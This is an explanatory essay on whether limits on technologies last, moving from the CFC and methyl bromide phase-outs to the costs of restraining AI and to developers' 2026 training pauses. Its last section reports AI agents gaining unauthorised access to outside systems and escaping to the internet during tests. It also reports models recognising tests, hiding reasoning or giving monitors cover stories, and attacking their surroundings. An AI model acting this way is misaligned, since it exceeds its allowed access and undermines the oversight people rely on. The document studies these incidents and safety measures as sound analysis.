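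The treaty's effect is harder to separate from the effect of the science. In March 1988, six months after the signing, researchers established that CFCs were causing the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and DuPont announced within days that it would stop making them. González and Zaelke partly credit consumer boycotts for the ozone layer's recovery. Dugoua doubts that consumers drove the research, because patents also rose sharply for almost all of the six replacements used only in industry, for example in large chillers. But the discovery also led manufacturers to expect stricter laws, which would have encouraged research on industrial uses too. Her study is therefore stronger evidence that companies respond when they expect lasting limits than that this treaty was decisive.

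The choice of molecules may exaggerate the effect as well. Twelve of the 14 come from a December 1988 report, written after companies had more than a year to decide which candidates to work on. Patent counts also don't measure how much cheaper the replacements became.

### Was giving up CFCs ever expensive?

Someone who thinks that cheap substitutes explain lasting restraint can reply that CFCs were never worth much. If a refrigerator contains $2 worth of CFCs, a replacement at five times the price adds only $8 to the refrigerator's price, plus the cost of any redesign. CFCs brought in about 2% of DuPont's revenue. A 1987 US government analysis found that the benefits of the treaty, mostly avoided cancers, would far exceed the cost to industry.

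The economist Scott Barrett theorizes that large environmental treaties hold together only when cutting pollution is cheap, because countries that sign are tempted to let the others do the work. But when cutting pollution is cheap, countries would have made most of the cuts without a treaty.

Dugoua answers that the treaty's first step lowered the cost of the next one. Suppose governments will accept any measure that costs up to 10. In 1987 a 50% cut costs 8 and a complete ban costs 40, so they agree on the cut. To comply, companies develop replacements, and three years later a complete ban costs only 9. Governments then accept the ban they would have rejected in 1987, although their limit is still 10.

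The order of events fits this. Industry lobbied against a complete ban in 1987 and diplomats failed to get one, but governments agreed to one in 1990. The science had become more alarming in the meantime, though, so governments may also have been willing to give up more. Both changes probably helped, and Dugoua's data can't show which mattered more.

Either way, a researcher who recorded only the products on sale in 1986 would have underestimated how long this restraint would last. Asking chemists at the time how soon they expected a replacement and what they expected it to cost would have been better.

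The replacements, HFCs, do not deplete the ozone layer, but they warm the climate. An amendment to the treaty now restricts them too, and *Automated fragment identification for electron ionisation mass spectrometry* (2021) reports that a third family of chemicals, hydrofluoroolefins, is replacing them in refrigeration and foams.

### Methyl bromide

The same treaty covers methyl bromide, a gas that kills pests in soil, stored food and buildings. Farmers have used it to clear fields before planting. American law required production to end by January 2001, but Congress moved the date to 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004). Developed countries had to stop producing and importing the gas in 2005 and developing countries in 2015, except for "critical uses" that had no technically and economically feasible alternative.

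At first the exceptions were very large. Down To Earth (2004), an Indian environmental magazine, reported that developed countries had won them by arguing that no economically viable substitute existed. The table shows the amounts that governments approved, taken from the UN Environment Programme's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024).

| Year | Exemptions, in tonnes |
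|---|---|
| 2005 | about 16,000 |
| 2008 | 6,990 |
| 2011 | 2,343 |
| 2014 | 484 |
| 2015 | 745 |
| 2018 | 244 |
| 2021 | 70 |
| 2024 | 3.9 |

The rise in 2015 came when developing countries reached their own deadline and needed exemptions too. Countries submitted more than 140 requests for 2005 but only one for 2025, from Canada, for 2.85 tonnes. The last exemption on UNEP's list is for 2025.

The exemptions almost disappeared in the two decades after 2005, when this restraint had seemed to be eroding badly. This was partly because of their design. Each exemption expired unless governments renewed it, whereas the American ban on offshore drilling leases needed renewal to stay in force. A committee of experts could recommend less than a country had requested if it found that alternatives would work. Developed countries also had to show that they had research programmes to find replacements,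 a requirement that UNEP's decision for 2024 repeats.

The last user was a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island. Its exemption stayed at just over 5 tonnes a year from 2011 to 2022, while most other users around the world switched to other treatments. It started to fall only after 2022. A chemical company has little reason to develop and license a product for one nursery, so restraint may be least likely to produce substitutes for the last few users who need them. But an exemption for so few users does little damage.

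Methyl bromide provides weaker evidence than CFCs do that limits cause invention. Nobody has compared research on its replacements with research on similar chemicals, and some of the alternatives were old pesticides. UNEP's experts also warn that smaller exemptions don't prove that users switched, because some may have drawn on old stocks. They think that about 1,000 tonnes may remain in stocks that countries don't have to report. The treaty also exempts the treatment of goods for quarantine, so the figures leave out that use.

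### Why research follows the market

Economists use the term *directed technical change* for researchers' tendency to work on the technology whose improvements will earn the most. If 90% of drivers have petrol cars, an improvement to petrol engines is worth more than an equal improvement to electric motors. Petrol engines therefore get better, more people buy them, and the next researcher has even more reason to work on them. A leading technology can become locked in this way, even if its rival would have been just as good with the same amount of research.

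Lemoine describes a force that works against lock-in. As a technology improves, what it produces gets cheaper, so further improvements may earn less. He cites William Nordhaus's finding that ordinary light bulbs barely improved after 1920, while other kinds of lighting advanced. In Lemoine's model of energy, if better machines can easily replace the fuel they run on, research stays with the leading technology, which keeps its lead. If better machines still need plenty of fuel, as he thinks is realistic, researchers eventually move to the rival technology, and it can overtake the leading one.

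Limiting the leading technology speeds up the shift to substitutes by shrinking that technology's market. In Lemoine's simulations, coal gives way to gas and then to renewable energy without any policy, but very slowly. A tax starting at $132 per tonne of carbon dioxide immediately moves most research to renewables and brings the transition forward by two centuries. Requiring at least 20% renewable energy also redirects enough research to start a transition, while smaller requirements bring much smaller benefits. Subsidising research on renewables without taxing fossil fuels is only half as valuable as the tax, because people keep burning a lot of coal and gas.

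These results come from a model, and nobody can check the two centuries it covers. But they suggest that a weak limit may do little to produce a substitute, and that funding research on one works less well if the old technology stays unrestricted.

### Renewable energy and AI that assists people

Drago uses renewable energy to argue that people can steer AI. Fossil fuels once had no good substitute either, he writes, but governments and investors supported wind and solar power for years before these could compete. He wants the same support for AI that helps people do their jobs instead of replacing them. He also expects harmful technologies to create what he calls countermarkets. As companies automate jobs, workers will pay for tools that keep them employable. Since there are far more workers than employers, the makers of those tools will have more customers to learn from and may improve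 their products faster.

The comparison with energy supports only part of Drago's argument. Renewables now produce about a third of the world's electricity, not close to half as he writes, but they have become cheap, in large part because of public support. Governments mostly subsidised them while people went on burning coal, so the example shows that policy can create a substitute over decades, but not that restraint did so.

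Drago is answering the founders of Mechanize, who accept that AI will assist workers for a while because its abilities are still limited. They argue that systems that replace workers entirely will be far more competitive in the long run, so somebody will build them, and that any country that refuses to adopt AI will fall far behind. Like them, Drago has a commercial stake in the argument, since his company, Workshop Labs, is developing AI models that serve individual users.

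Drago replies that assistance was more useful than automation when he wrote in 2025, and that AI companies depend on a small number of researchers who could work on something else. The first point is weaker now, because autonomous systems have improved a great deal since. He also admits that time may be short. Workers who have lost their incomes can't buy tools, so the countermarket could collapse if automation comes first.

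The CFC case suggests a better reply. The replacements were expected to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and would have lost in an open market. They succeeded because the treaty phased out CFCs. It also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that hadn't joined and threatened to ban imports of products made with CFCs, so countries gained little by staying out. Even if Mechanize is right that assisting systems would lose in open competition, they could therefore still be an adequate substitute under a limit that most countries enforced. The wider the gap between them and the restricted systems, the less adequate they would be, and the more tempted countries would be to stay out.

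Research on a new refrigerant does little to make CFCs more useful, but a better AI model for assisting programmers may need only modest changes to work alone. If so, a limit on autonomous systems could encourage research on assistants that also makes autonomous systems more valuable, and abstaining would mean giving up more as the substitute improved.

### How long does a replacement take?

Companies invest in a replacement only if they expect the limit to last. Suppose a replacement costs €100 million to develop and would earn €20 million a year while a ban is in force. It makes a profit only if the ban lasts more than five years after the product is ready. If companies expect repeal within three years, they won't develop it, complying with the ban will stay expensive, and repeal becomes more likely. If they expect the ban to last, they may develop a replacement that helps it last. The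 same ban can therefore succeed or fail depending on how long companies expect it to last, and this is roughly how 1981 differed from 1987.

Who sells the replacement also matters. DuPont could expect to sell the new refrigerants to its old customers, and the companies with the most CFC patents also obtained the most patents on replacements. The limit also attracted newcomers. Of the 566 firms that patented replacements after 1987, 87% had never done so before. Companies that can't make the replacement have more reason to fight the limit. A coal company, for example, has no particular advantage in making solar panels.

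Finally, the substitute has to arrive before fear fades too far. In the illustrative model, fear starts at 100 and halves every five years, so restraint that costs 50 a year lasts five years. If research cuts that cost by 10% a year, restraint lasts almost 21 years, and if it cuts the cost by 20% a year, the cost always stays below the fear. If the 10% cuts begin only after two years, about as long as patenting took to respond to the Montreal Protocol, restraint lasts 14 and a half years. With the same delay but a starting cost of 80, restraint ends after about 19 months, before the research has produced anything. A limit is therefore least likely to produce its own substitute when going without the technology costs the most.

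Morris and colleagues expect a sudden rush for a substitute to raise prices. The Montreal Protocol avoided much of that rise by giving manufacturers 11 years to make the first 50% cut. They could start with easy reductions, such as recycling, and keep selling CFCs while they developed replacements. That timetable suits a gas that does its damage over decades, but after an AI attack, a government might be unwilling to let companies keep running similar systems for years while they work on something safer.

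## How valuable is AI, and what could replace it?

How much people would lose by limiting AI depends on which kinds of AI they give up. To compare the possible limits, we need to know what AI is worth now, what people expect it to be worth later, and what would remain available under each limit.

### What developers earn

The most reliable figures come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its revenue from July to September was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). Its revenue for all of 2025 was $4.59 billion (Mint, *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*, 2026).

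OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes no such accounts. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) relies on one unnamed person for its figure and warns that the two companies have calculated revenue differently. In September, a press report put OpenAI's annualised revenue, a projection from recent sales, at nearly $70 billion, but the company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, later said it was close to $50 billion at the end of that month. It was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to unnamed people cited in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

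Together the two companies took in roughly $27 billion in the third quarter, or $108 billion a year at that pace. That is only about three times the roughly $36 billion Japan spent on extra fuel in fiscal 2013 because of its nuclear restraint, which lasted despite the expense.

Revenue is only a rough guide to what people would lose by abstaining from AI. It leaves out people who use AI without paying. OpenAI has about 100 million paying customers, 8.5% of its weekly users according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), so more than a billion people use ChatGPT for free. Revenue also includes sales that AI has taken from older products. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that growth in Google's search revenue slowed from 19% to 12% within two quarters, as users read AI summaries instead of following links. If those users went back to ordinary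 search results, they would lose only the added convenience of the summaries.

The developers don't keep much of the money either. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, and OpenAI reportedly lost $10.9 billion. Much of what they earn goes to the companies that supply their computing power. Google's cloud division more than doubled its sales in a year and more than tripled its operating income (The Business Times, *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth*, 2026). Not all of that growth comes from AI, but for now the suppliers probably have more profit to lose from restraint than the developers do.

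### What other firms have gained

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of American firms said they were using AI from December 2025 to May 2026. Between 20% and 23% expected to be using it six months later, including those already using it. Large firms are much more likely to use AI. Distribution Strategy Group's *Census Bureau Data Show Wholesale Trade Lagging National AI Adoption Rate* (2026) gives a rate of 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026), Willison calculates from the Bureau's data that the rate among firms with at least 250 employees had reached 40.7% by October.

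The long-run trend is harder to determine because the Bureau changed its survey question. It used to ask whether firms used AI to produce goods or services, and by that measure adoption rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, which made the rate jump. Surveys of other groups give much higher numbers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites one in which about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work.

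A firm that uses AI may still be able to do without it. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of their firms used AI, nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI regularly, but average use was only an hour and a half a week. The survey came out in February 2026, before most of that year's growth in AI sales.

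More recent evidence on profits points the same way. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey published in August (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that the share of large organisations scaling up AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, had risen from 27% to 40% in a year. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. The gains may still have grown, because the survey counts a firm whose gain rose from 1% to 10% the same way in both years. Workers may also keep some of the benefit, for instance by finishing reports sooner without producing more of them.

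Anthropic's revenue could grow twelvefold in a year while most firms noticed little effect from AI because a small number of customers account for most of that revenue. According to the research firm Sacra, about 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 brought in 74% of the past year's revenue, and some 40 million smaller customers brought in the rest. The five largest accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before, according to figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). The economy as a whole could therefore give up today's AI at fairly little economic cost, but some companies could not, and they are rich and well organised.

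Smaller companies may object too. Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026) summarises a US Chamber of Commerce survey in which 78% of small businesses that use AI said that limiting access would slow their growth, and 75% said it would hurt their profits. The Chamber is a business lobby, and two-thirds of its respondents used AI, over three times the Census rate, so they probably weren't typical. None of them had tried going without AI, either. But owners who expect to lose money may still lobby their representatives against limits, even if they're wrong about the losses.

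### What people expect

The executives who had seen so little effect expected AI, on average, to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, and to cut employment by 0.7%. A 0.8% rise in the output of the whole American economy, which is about $30 trillion a year, would be worth $240 billion a year. That is more than twice what Anthropic and OpenAI now earn worldwide, but far short of the overwhelming advantage that Mechanize's founders predict.

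Investors are more hopeful. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) values Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion at its offer price, counting shares promised to staff. That is 22 times annual revenue at the third-quarter pace, which makes sense only if profits eventually become enormous.

The companies that build data centres are betting on the same future. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the companies' own plans and finds that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta intend to make $720–740 billion of capital investments in 2026, most of them related to AI. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Bank of America estimates that spending will reach up to $1.16 trillion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

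Expected value changes too quickly to be a good measure of what people would give up by abstaining from AI. The four companies lost about $900 billion in market value on 29 October after they reported their results. A researcher who used share prices would have concluded on Friday that abstaining meant giving up much less than it had on Wednesday, though AI could still do the same things.

A temporary halt would destroy only a small part of the expected value. Suppose everyone halts for a year and all of Anthropic's future profits arrive a year late. If investors discount future money by 10% a year, the $1.5 trillion value of those profits falls by about $140 billion. The loss is much larger if the halt continues indefinitely, or if rivals keep operating and take Anthropic's customers.

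AI companies would still owe some of their committed spending during a ban on deploying their models. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports that Anthropic has committed to $895.4 billion of spending, mostly on computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. That is slightly more than a year's revenue at the current pace. OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion by the end of the decade. Such a ban would leave both companies with expensive equipment they couldn't use, like the rig owners during the 2010 drilling halt. Lenders and chip makers would then have reason to lobby for the ban to end early.

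But the shareholders can't necessarily end restraint themselves, because Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the votes and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. When the shares began trading, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems", whatever the business or political pressure (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*).

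AI's present and expected value probably put pressure on governments in different ways. If a ban took away tools that people use every day, voters would notice within hours, as Germans noticed their electricity bills in 2022. Voters wouldn't notice the loss of a discovery that a better model would have made in 2028, but officials and investors think about such losses. In September 2026, when only about a fifth of American firms were using AI, the White House issued an executive order to inaugurate an "era of super intelligence". So expected value seems likely to matter more in disputes over training, and present value in disputes over use.

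### What armed forces gain

Armed forces disclose much less about what AI does for them, and both they and their suppliers have reasons to exaggerate. The clearest gains are in processing information. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Emelia Probasco, 2024) describes an American army corps in which about 20 people, using software that combines data and identifies possible targets, matched the output of a cell of about 2,000 during the Iraq war. The comparison comes largely from the unit's own exercises, which can't show how well the software would identify targets in a confused battle. Britain's *Strategic Defence Review* (2025) nonetheless promised more than £1 billion for a network linking sensors, commanders and weapons by 2027.

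In Ukraine, AI helps drones keep following a target after jamming cuts the pilot's radio link. Kateryna Bondar, in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), reports that this can raise the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. Much of the gain depends on the amount of jamming and the pilots' skill, so the figures won't apply everywhere.

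General models matter more in planning and cyber operations. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations, with AI doing 80–90% of the work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work. That year the Pentagon agreed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Even if the Pentagon spent all $800 million in one quarter, that would be about 3% of what Anthropic and OpenAI took in between July and September 2026.

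The American defence budget shows a similar gap between present use and hopes for the future. For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, a little over 1% of planned defence spending. But in its AI strategy of January 2026 it asked for the newest commercial models to reach military users within 30 days of release, so officials evidently don't think last year's models are good enough.

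The AI in drones and the AI in office software have very different substitutes. The program that steers a drone towards a vehicle is small and narrow, and armies already have it, so a halt to training frontier models would hardly affect it. An army could replace targeting software with the 2,000 people it used to employ for the work, and in peacetime the main cost would be their salaries. In a war it would also lose speed, which would matter less if the enemy had given up AI too. A newer general model probably gives the greatest advantage over an older one in cyber operations, because a defender who misses a flaw may lose to an attacker whose model finds it.

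### Four kinds of restraint

The table compares four limits that a government might impose. The comparison is for the case where other countries impose the same limit, because a country gives up more under any of the four if its rivals ignore the limit.

| What is restrained | Best substitute | What people lose | Who loses most |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | Human labour, search engines and ordinary software | Nearly everything AI now does, at once | Over a billion users, companies that have reorganised around AI, armed forces, developers |
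| Deployment of frontier models | Older, smaller and open models | The hardest tasks, which only the best models can do | Frontier developers and their largest customers |
| Training of stronger models | The models that already exist | Little at first, then more each month | Investors, data centre builders, governments hoping for a military lead |
| Highly autonomous systems | The same models with human approval, and narrower tools | Work that AI does unattended | Software companies, firms automating office work, the developers' own research teams |

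We therefore learn very little from one overall judgment that AI is irreplaceable. Mechanize's founders, for example, may be right about the first limit but wrong about the third.

### Why a training halt starts cheap

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a Capabilities Index. The best score has lately risen by 14 to 15 points a year. GPT-4 scored about 126 in 2023, and GPT-5 scored 150 in 2025. Stopping the training of stronger models for a year would therefore mean giving up a gain about three-fifths as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

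The total loss grows faster than the length of a halt in training. If the frontier would otherwise have risen by 14.5 points a year, users are 14.5 points behind after one year and 29 behind after two. Because the gap grows steadily, it averages 7.25 points over the first year and 14.5 points over the full two years. The two-year gap also lasts twice as long, so the total loss is four times as large. A six-month halt would cause a quarter of the loss of a one-year halt.

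This assumes that each point is worth the same. Nobody knows whether that is true, and OpenAI's recent sales are mixed evidence. They surged after the company launched GPT-6 in September 2026 but stayed flat after its successor, GPT-6.2, which users liked less. A small improvement might be worth a great deal if it let a model finish a job that the older model could only half complete, and almost nothing if the older model could already do the job.

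Most firms have also barely begun to use the models they have. If nine in ten executives see no effect on productivity, their firms could gain for years from better training, new software and reorganised work, even if the models never improved. AI's value to the economy might therefore keep growing early in a halt. People would lose the extra growth from newer models, but that loss would be hard to notice because they would never have had it.

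Falling prices further reduce the loss from a halt. In 2025 Epoch estimated that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance was falling between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. That estimate is too wide to forecast with, but prices are still falling. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra costs half as much as two other models in its range, and price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. If models at today's level became ten times cheaper during a halt, people could use them for work where AI is too expensive now. But some of these savings come from training smaller models to match larger ones. A halt only on stronger models would allow this, while under a halt on all training, further savings could come only from better chips and more efficient software.

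### Are open models good enough?

Open models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models by about four months, or roughly five points on Epoch's index. If a government withdrew the best closed models tomorrow, many users could switch to open ones, but they would lose something. Companies pay Anthropic $17 billion a quarter even though open models are much cheaper, so they must value the better results, or the security and support that come with them. Open models' test scores may also overstate their abilities if developers train them to do well on popular benchmarks.

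The form of a deployment limit matters as much as the quality of the substitute. Suppose a law lets companies release a model only four months after training, so that inspectors have time to examine it. Users then stay about five points behind where they would be without the law. If the law instead forbids releasing anything better than today's models, users are also five points behind after four months, but 29 behind after two years. Under the illustrative model, the first law would last much longer.

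Open models make restraint harder for a developer or country that acts alone. If the leading developers stopped training and others carried on, open models would catch up in about four months. They might take longer if they were trained on the leaders' outputs, since there would be no new outputs to copy. Either way, customers would soon have a free alternative as good as the halted models, so the leaders would lose sales while users lost little. A single company that held back would also lose a lot of money, with little loss to society, because each developer's model has close substitutes.

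A gas plant can replace a reactor's electricity without any risk of a meltdown, but a model that can do nearly everything a frontier model does can probably also do much of the same harm. If a frontier model had just attacked somebody, officials would have to ask whether a model only five points weaker was any safer. The better an older model works as a substitute, the less safety people may gain by switching to it. A training halt has the same weakness in its first months, because it leaves the existing models as dangerous as they were. It helps mainly by preventing more dangerous ones.

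This argument has limits, because a more useful model isn't necessarily more dangerous. A weaker model might write invoices well but lack an ability crucial to causing harm, such as hiding its actions from the people monitoring it. Developers may also have had time to find an older model's faults. But someone would have to check each model, and the companies selling the substitute shouldn't be the only ones to do so.

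### Keeping a person in charge

Limits on autonomy avoid part of this problem because they change how people use a model, not just which model they use. The cheapest substitute for an AI agent is often the same agent with a person approving its work. How much of the benefit remains depends on how long the approval takes. Suppose an agent can do a job that would take a person four hours. If a person needs half an hour to check the result, the firm still saves three and a half hours, or seven-eighths of the time. If checking takes three hours, the firm saves only a quarter.

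Checking AI's work is quick for a translated letter and slow for a large program full of subtle errors. Software would therefore lose the most from restraint on AI's autonomy, and it is where developers have handed over the most work. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026. The Standard reports that the company has nonetheless considered requiring human review of decisions in some of its research and development. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports a reason from the company's prospectus, where it warns investors that using AI to speed up research may advance the models' abilities faster than it can develop safety measures.

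Some researchers want to build systems that would need less supervision because they don't pursue goals. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and his colleagues describe one design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would have two parts. The first would produce theories that could explain the available data, and the second would weigh those theories to answer questions with probabilities. A doctor could ask how likely a drug is to damage the liver, and the system would answer, say, 12%, without taking steps to get the drug approved or banned.

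Bengio and colleagues also propose using such a system as a guard for ordinary agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action would cause serious harm, and the software would block the action if that chance were too high. This would make agents safer to use instead of replacing them, and forgoing agents might then mean giving up even more. They describe the design and argue for it, but they don't test whether a full system could compete with commercial agents.

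In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that the danger of AI comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system, and that people can get most of what they want from "tool AI", which lacks the full combination. A self-driving car, for example, is autonomous but does only one thing. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is extremely good at its task but neither general nor autonomous.

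AlphaFold is the best evidence that narrow AI systems can be very valuable. Its developers released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, and two of the developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But AlphaFold depended on decades of laboratory measurements and a clear way to score each prediction. Few office jobs have comparable data or such a clear way to score results. A company that relied on narrow systems would also have to buy and maintain separate ones for invoices, contracts and complaints.

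There is also good evidence that general systems can be useful when they only advise. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, in *Generative AI at Work* (2025), studied more than 5,000 customer support workers, some of whom received suggested replies from an AI assistant. Those with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour, and inexperienced workers gained most. But the study compared the assistant with no AI, so it doesn't show how much a firm would lose by using an assistant instead of an agent that answers customers by itself.

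Buyers are increasingly choosing agents. The Straits Times credits agents with part of OpenAI's recovery in the third quarter, and Anthropic overtook OpenAI partly through sales of its coding tool. But agents aren't cheap to run. Meta has warned investors that its new agentic app needs a great deal of computing power, so narrower tools could still compete for repetitive work. For other work, non-agentic systems would probably need limits on agents to compete, just as the replacements for CFCs needed limits on CFCs.

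Such a limit would be difficult to enforce. Even if a system only answers questions, a program could repeatedly ask it which action is most likely to achieve a goal and carry out each answer. Bengio and colleagues recognise this danger and want technical and legal safeguards against it. Someone could also remove the approval step from a supervised agent in an afternoon, whereas a country would need years to rebuild its reactors.

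## How long have pauses after AI incidents lasted?

AI developers held back some of their own work several times in 2026, mostly after AI agents did things nobody had authorised. In July, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during similar tests. In September, an OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet.

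None of these incidents amounts to an AI attack, because the known harm was limited, but they give some idea of how developers might behave after one. The pauses that have clearly ended lasted between 11 days and several weeks. The developers say they ended these pauses because new safeguards were in place.

### Who paused what

Most of the pauses affected *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, with rewards for good results. The table draws mainly on the developers' own accounts in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

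| Developer | What it paused | How long | Condition for resuming | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research use of frontier models that could run code or reach the internet | From July; much work still on hold on 18 August | Stricter security for each kind of work | Resumed piece by piece |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | Two weeks in summer | Stronger security and wider monitoring | Resumed on a smaller scale |
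| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August, probably less than seven weeks | Working safeguards and more evidence that models behave as intended | Resumed under new requirements |
| Anthropic | Outside organisations' hacking tests of unreleased models | Some weeks, ending by 31 August | New safety practices for testers | Resumed during the investigation |
| Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks | Automatic monitoring, plus manual review of some | Most training resumed by 31 August; some environments still on hold |
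| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Additional safeguards | Resumed without live internet access |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | From late September | Better respect for limits and clearer reports to users | OpenAI dropped it and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| Anthropic | Start of training for its next frontier model | November to January, at least six weeks | Satisfactory progress on safety and security | Still in force in early December |

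The September dates come from The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI didn't say when it paused its largest run, but it was presumably after the July intrusion. Anthropic didn't say how much training it stopped. The commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems* compares Anthropic's pause with OpenAI's two-week one but suggests Anthropic's was smaller.

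The companies kept selling AI throughout. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on products for customers continued in August. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI released the model 27 days later, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that neither company had announced a general halt to releases by late November.

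Pauses this short delayed progress only slightly. OpenAI's two main training pauses lasted 25 days in total. At the recent pace, the best score on Epoch's index rises by about one point in that time, a fifth of the gap between closed and open models. Some training continued in August, so the real delay was probably shorter than 25 days.

OpenAI says its new security work came at great cost. The only outside figure is for the investigation of the July intrusion, which experts told Fortune probably used $4–15 million of computing, roughly one to three hours of OpenAI's revenue. The new monitoring will cost more over time, because it needs about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors.

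Most of these pauses ended while holding back was still cheap, so they can't show whether developers would continue once it became expensive.

### Were the conditions met?

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their own conditions and decided for themselves when they had met them. OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause only after it ended, and Anthropic did the same with most of its summer pauses, so outsiders couldn't compare the results with conditions stated in advance. OpenAI was also rewriting its main safety document at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

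OpenAI did state a condition beforehand for its largest run. On 18 August it said it wanted to check its safeguards and gather more evidence of *alignment*, meaning that its models behave as intended. It restarted the run ten days later and soon published some evidence. In one set of tests, models could attack the systems around them instead of solving a difficult task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. But OpenAI hadn't said what result would keep the run on hold.

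Good test results may also be misleading, because a model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that its November model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. More than two dozen people familiar with Anthropic's and OpenAI's internal debates told Mills (2026), for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or give monitors a cover story. Anthropic has acknowledged that its audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as its incidents revealed. No check on whether a model will respect its limits is as reliable as a Japanese inspector's check on whether the seawall at Tomari is finished.

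The September incident suggests that OpenAI's August safeguards were too weak. The company had tightened its network controls over the summer, yet a research model used a configuration error to get online less than four weeks after the largest run restarted. During the pause that followed, OpenAI told teams of agents to attack its defences, and some reached the live internet. The company fixed the flaws they found, and said the agents had found no easy route that would also have evaded its monitors.

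On 28 September, three days before training resumed, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described a full safety case, like those in aviation or nuclear power, as a goal, and OpenAI was still working on the rules.

Outside checks were limited. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes. Their review took place earlier in the year, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI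 resumed too soon in October.

ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* notes that Anthropic restarted outside hacking tests before it had finished investigating what went wrong. Anthropic had not promised to wait until it understood the cause, and better containment can make tests safer before anyone fully understands a model's behaviour.

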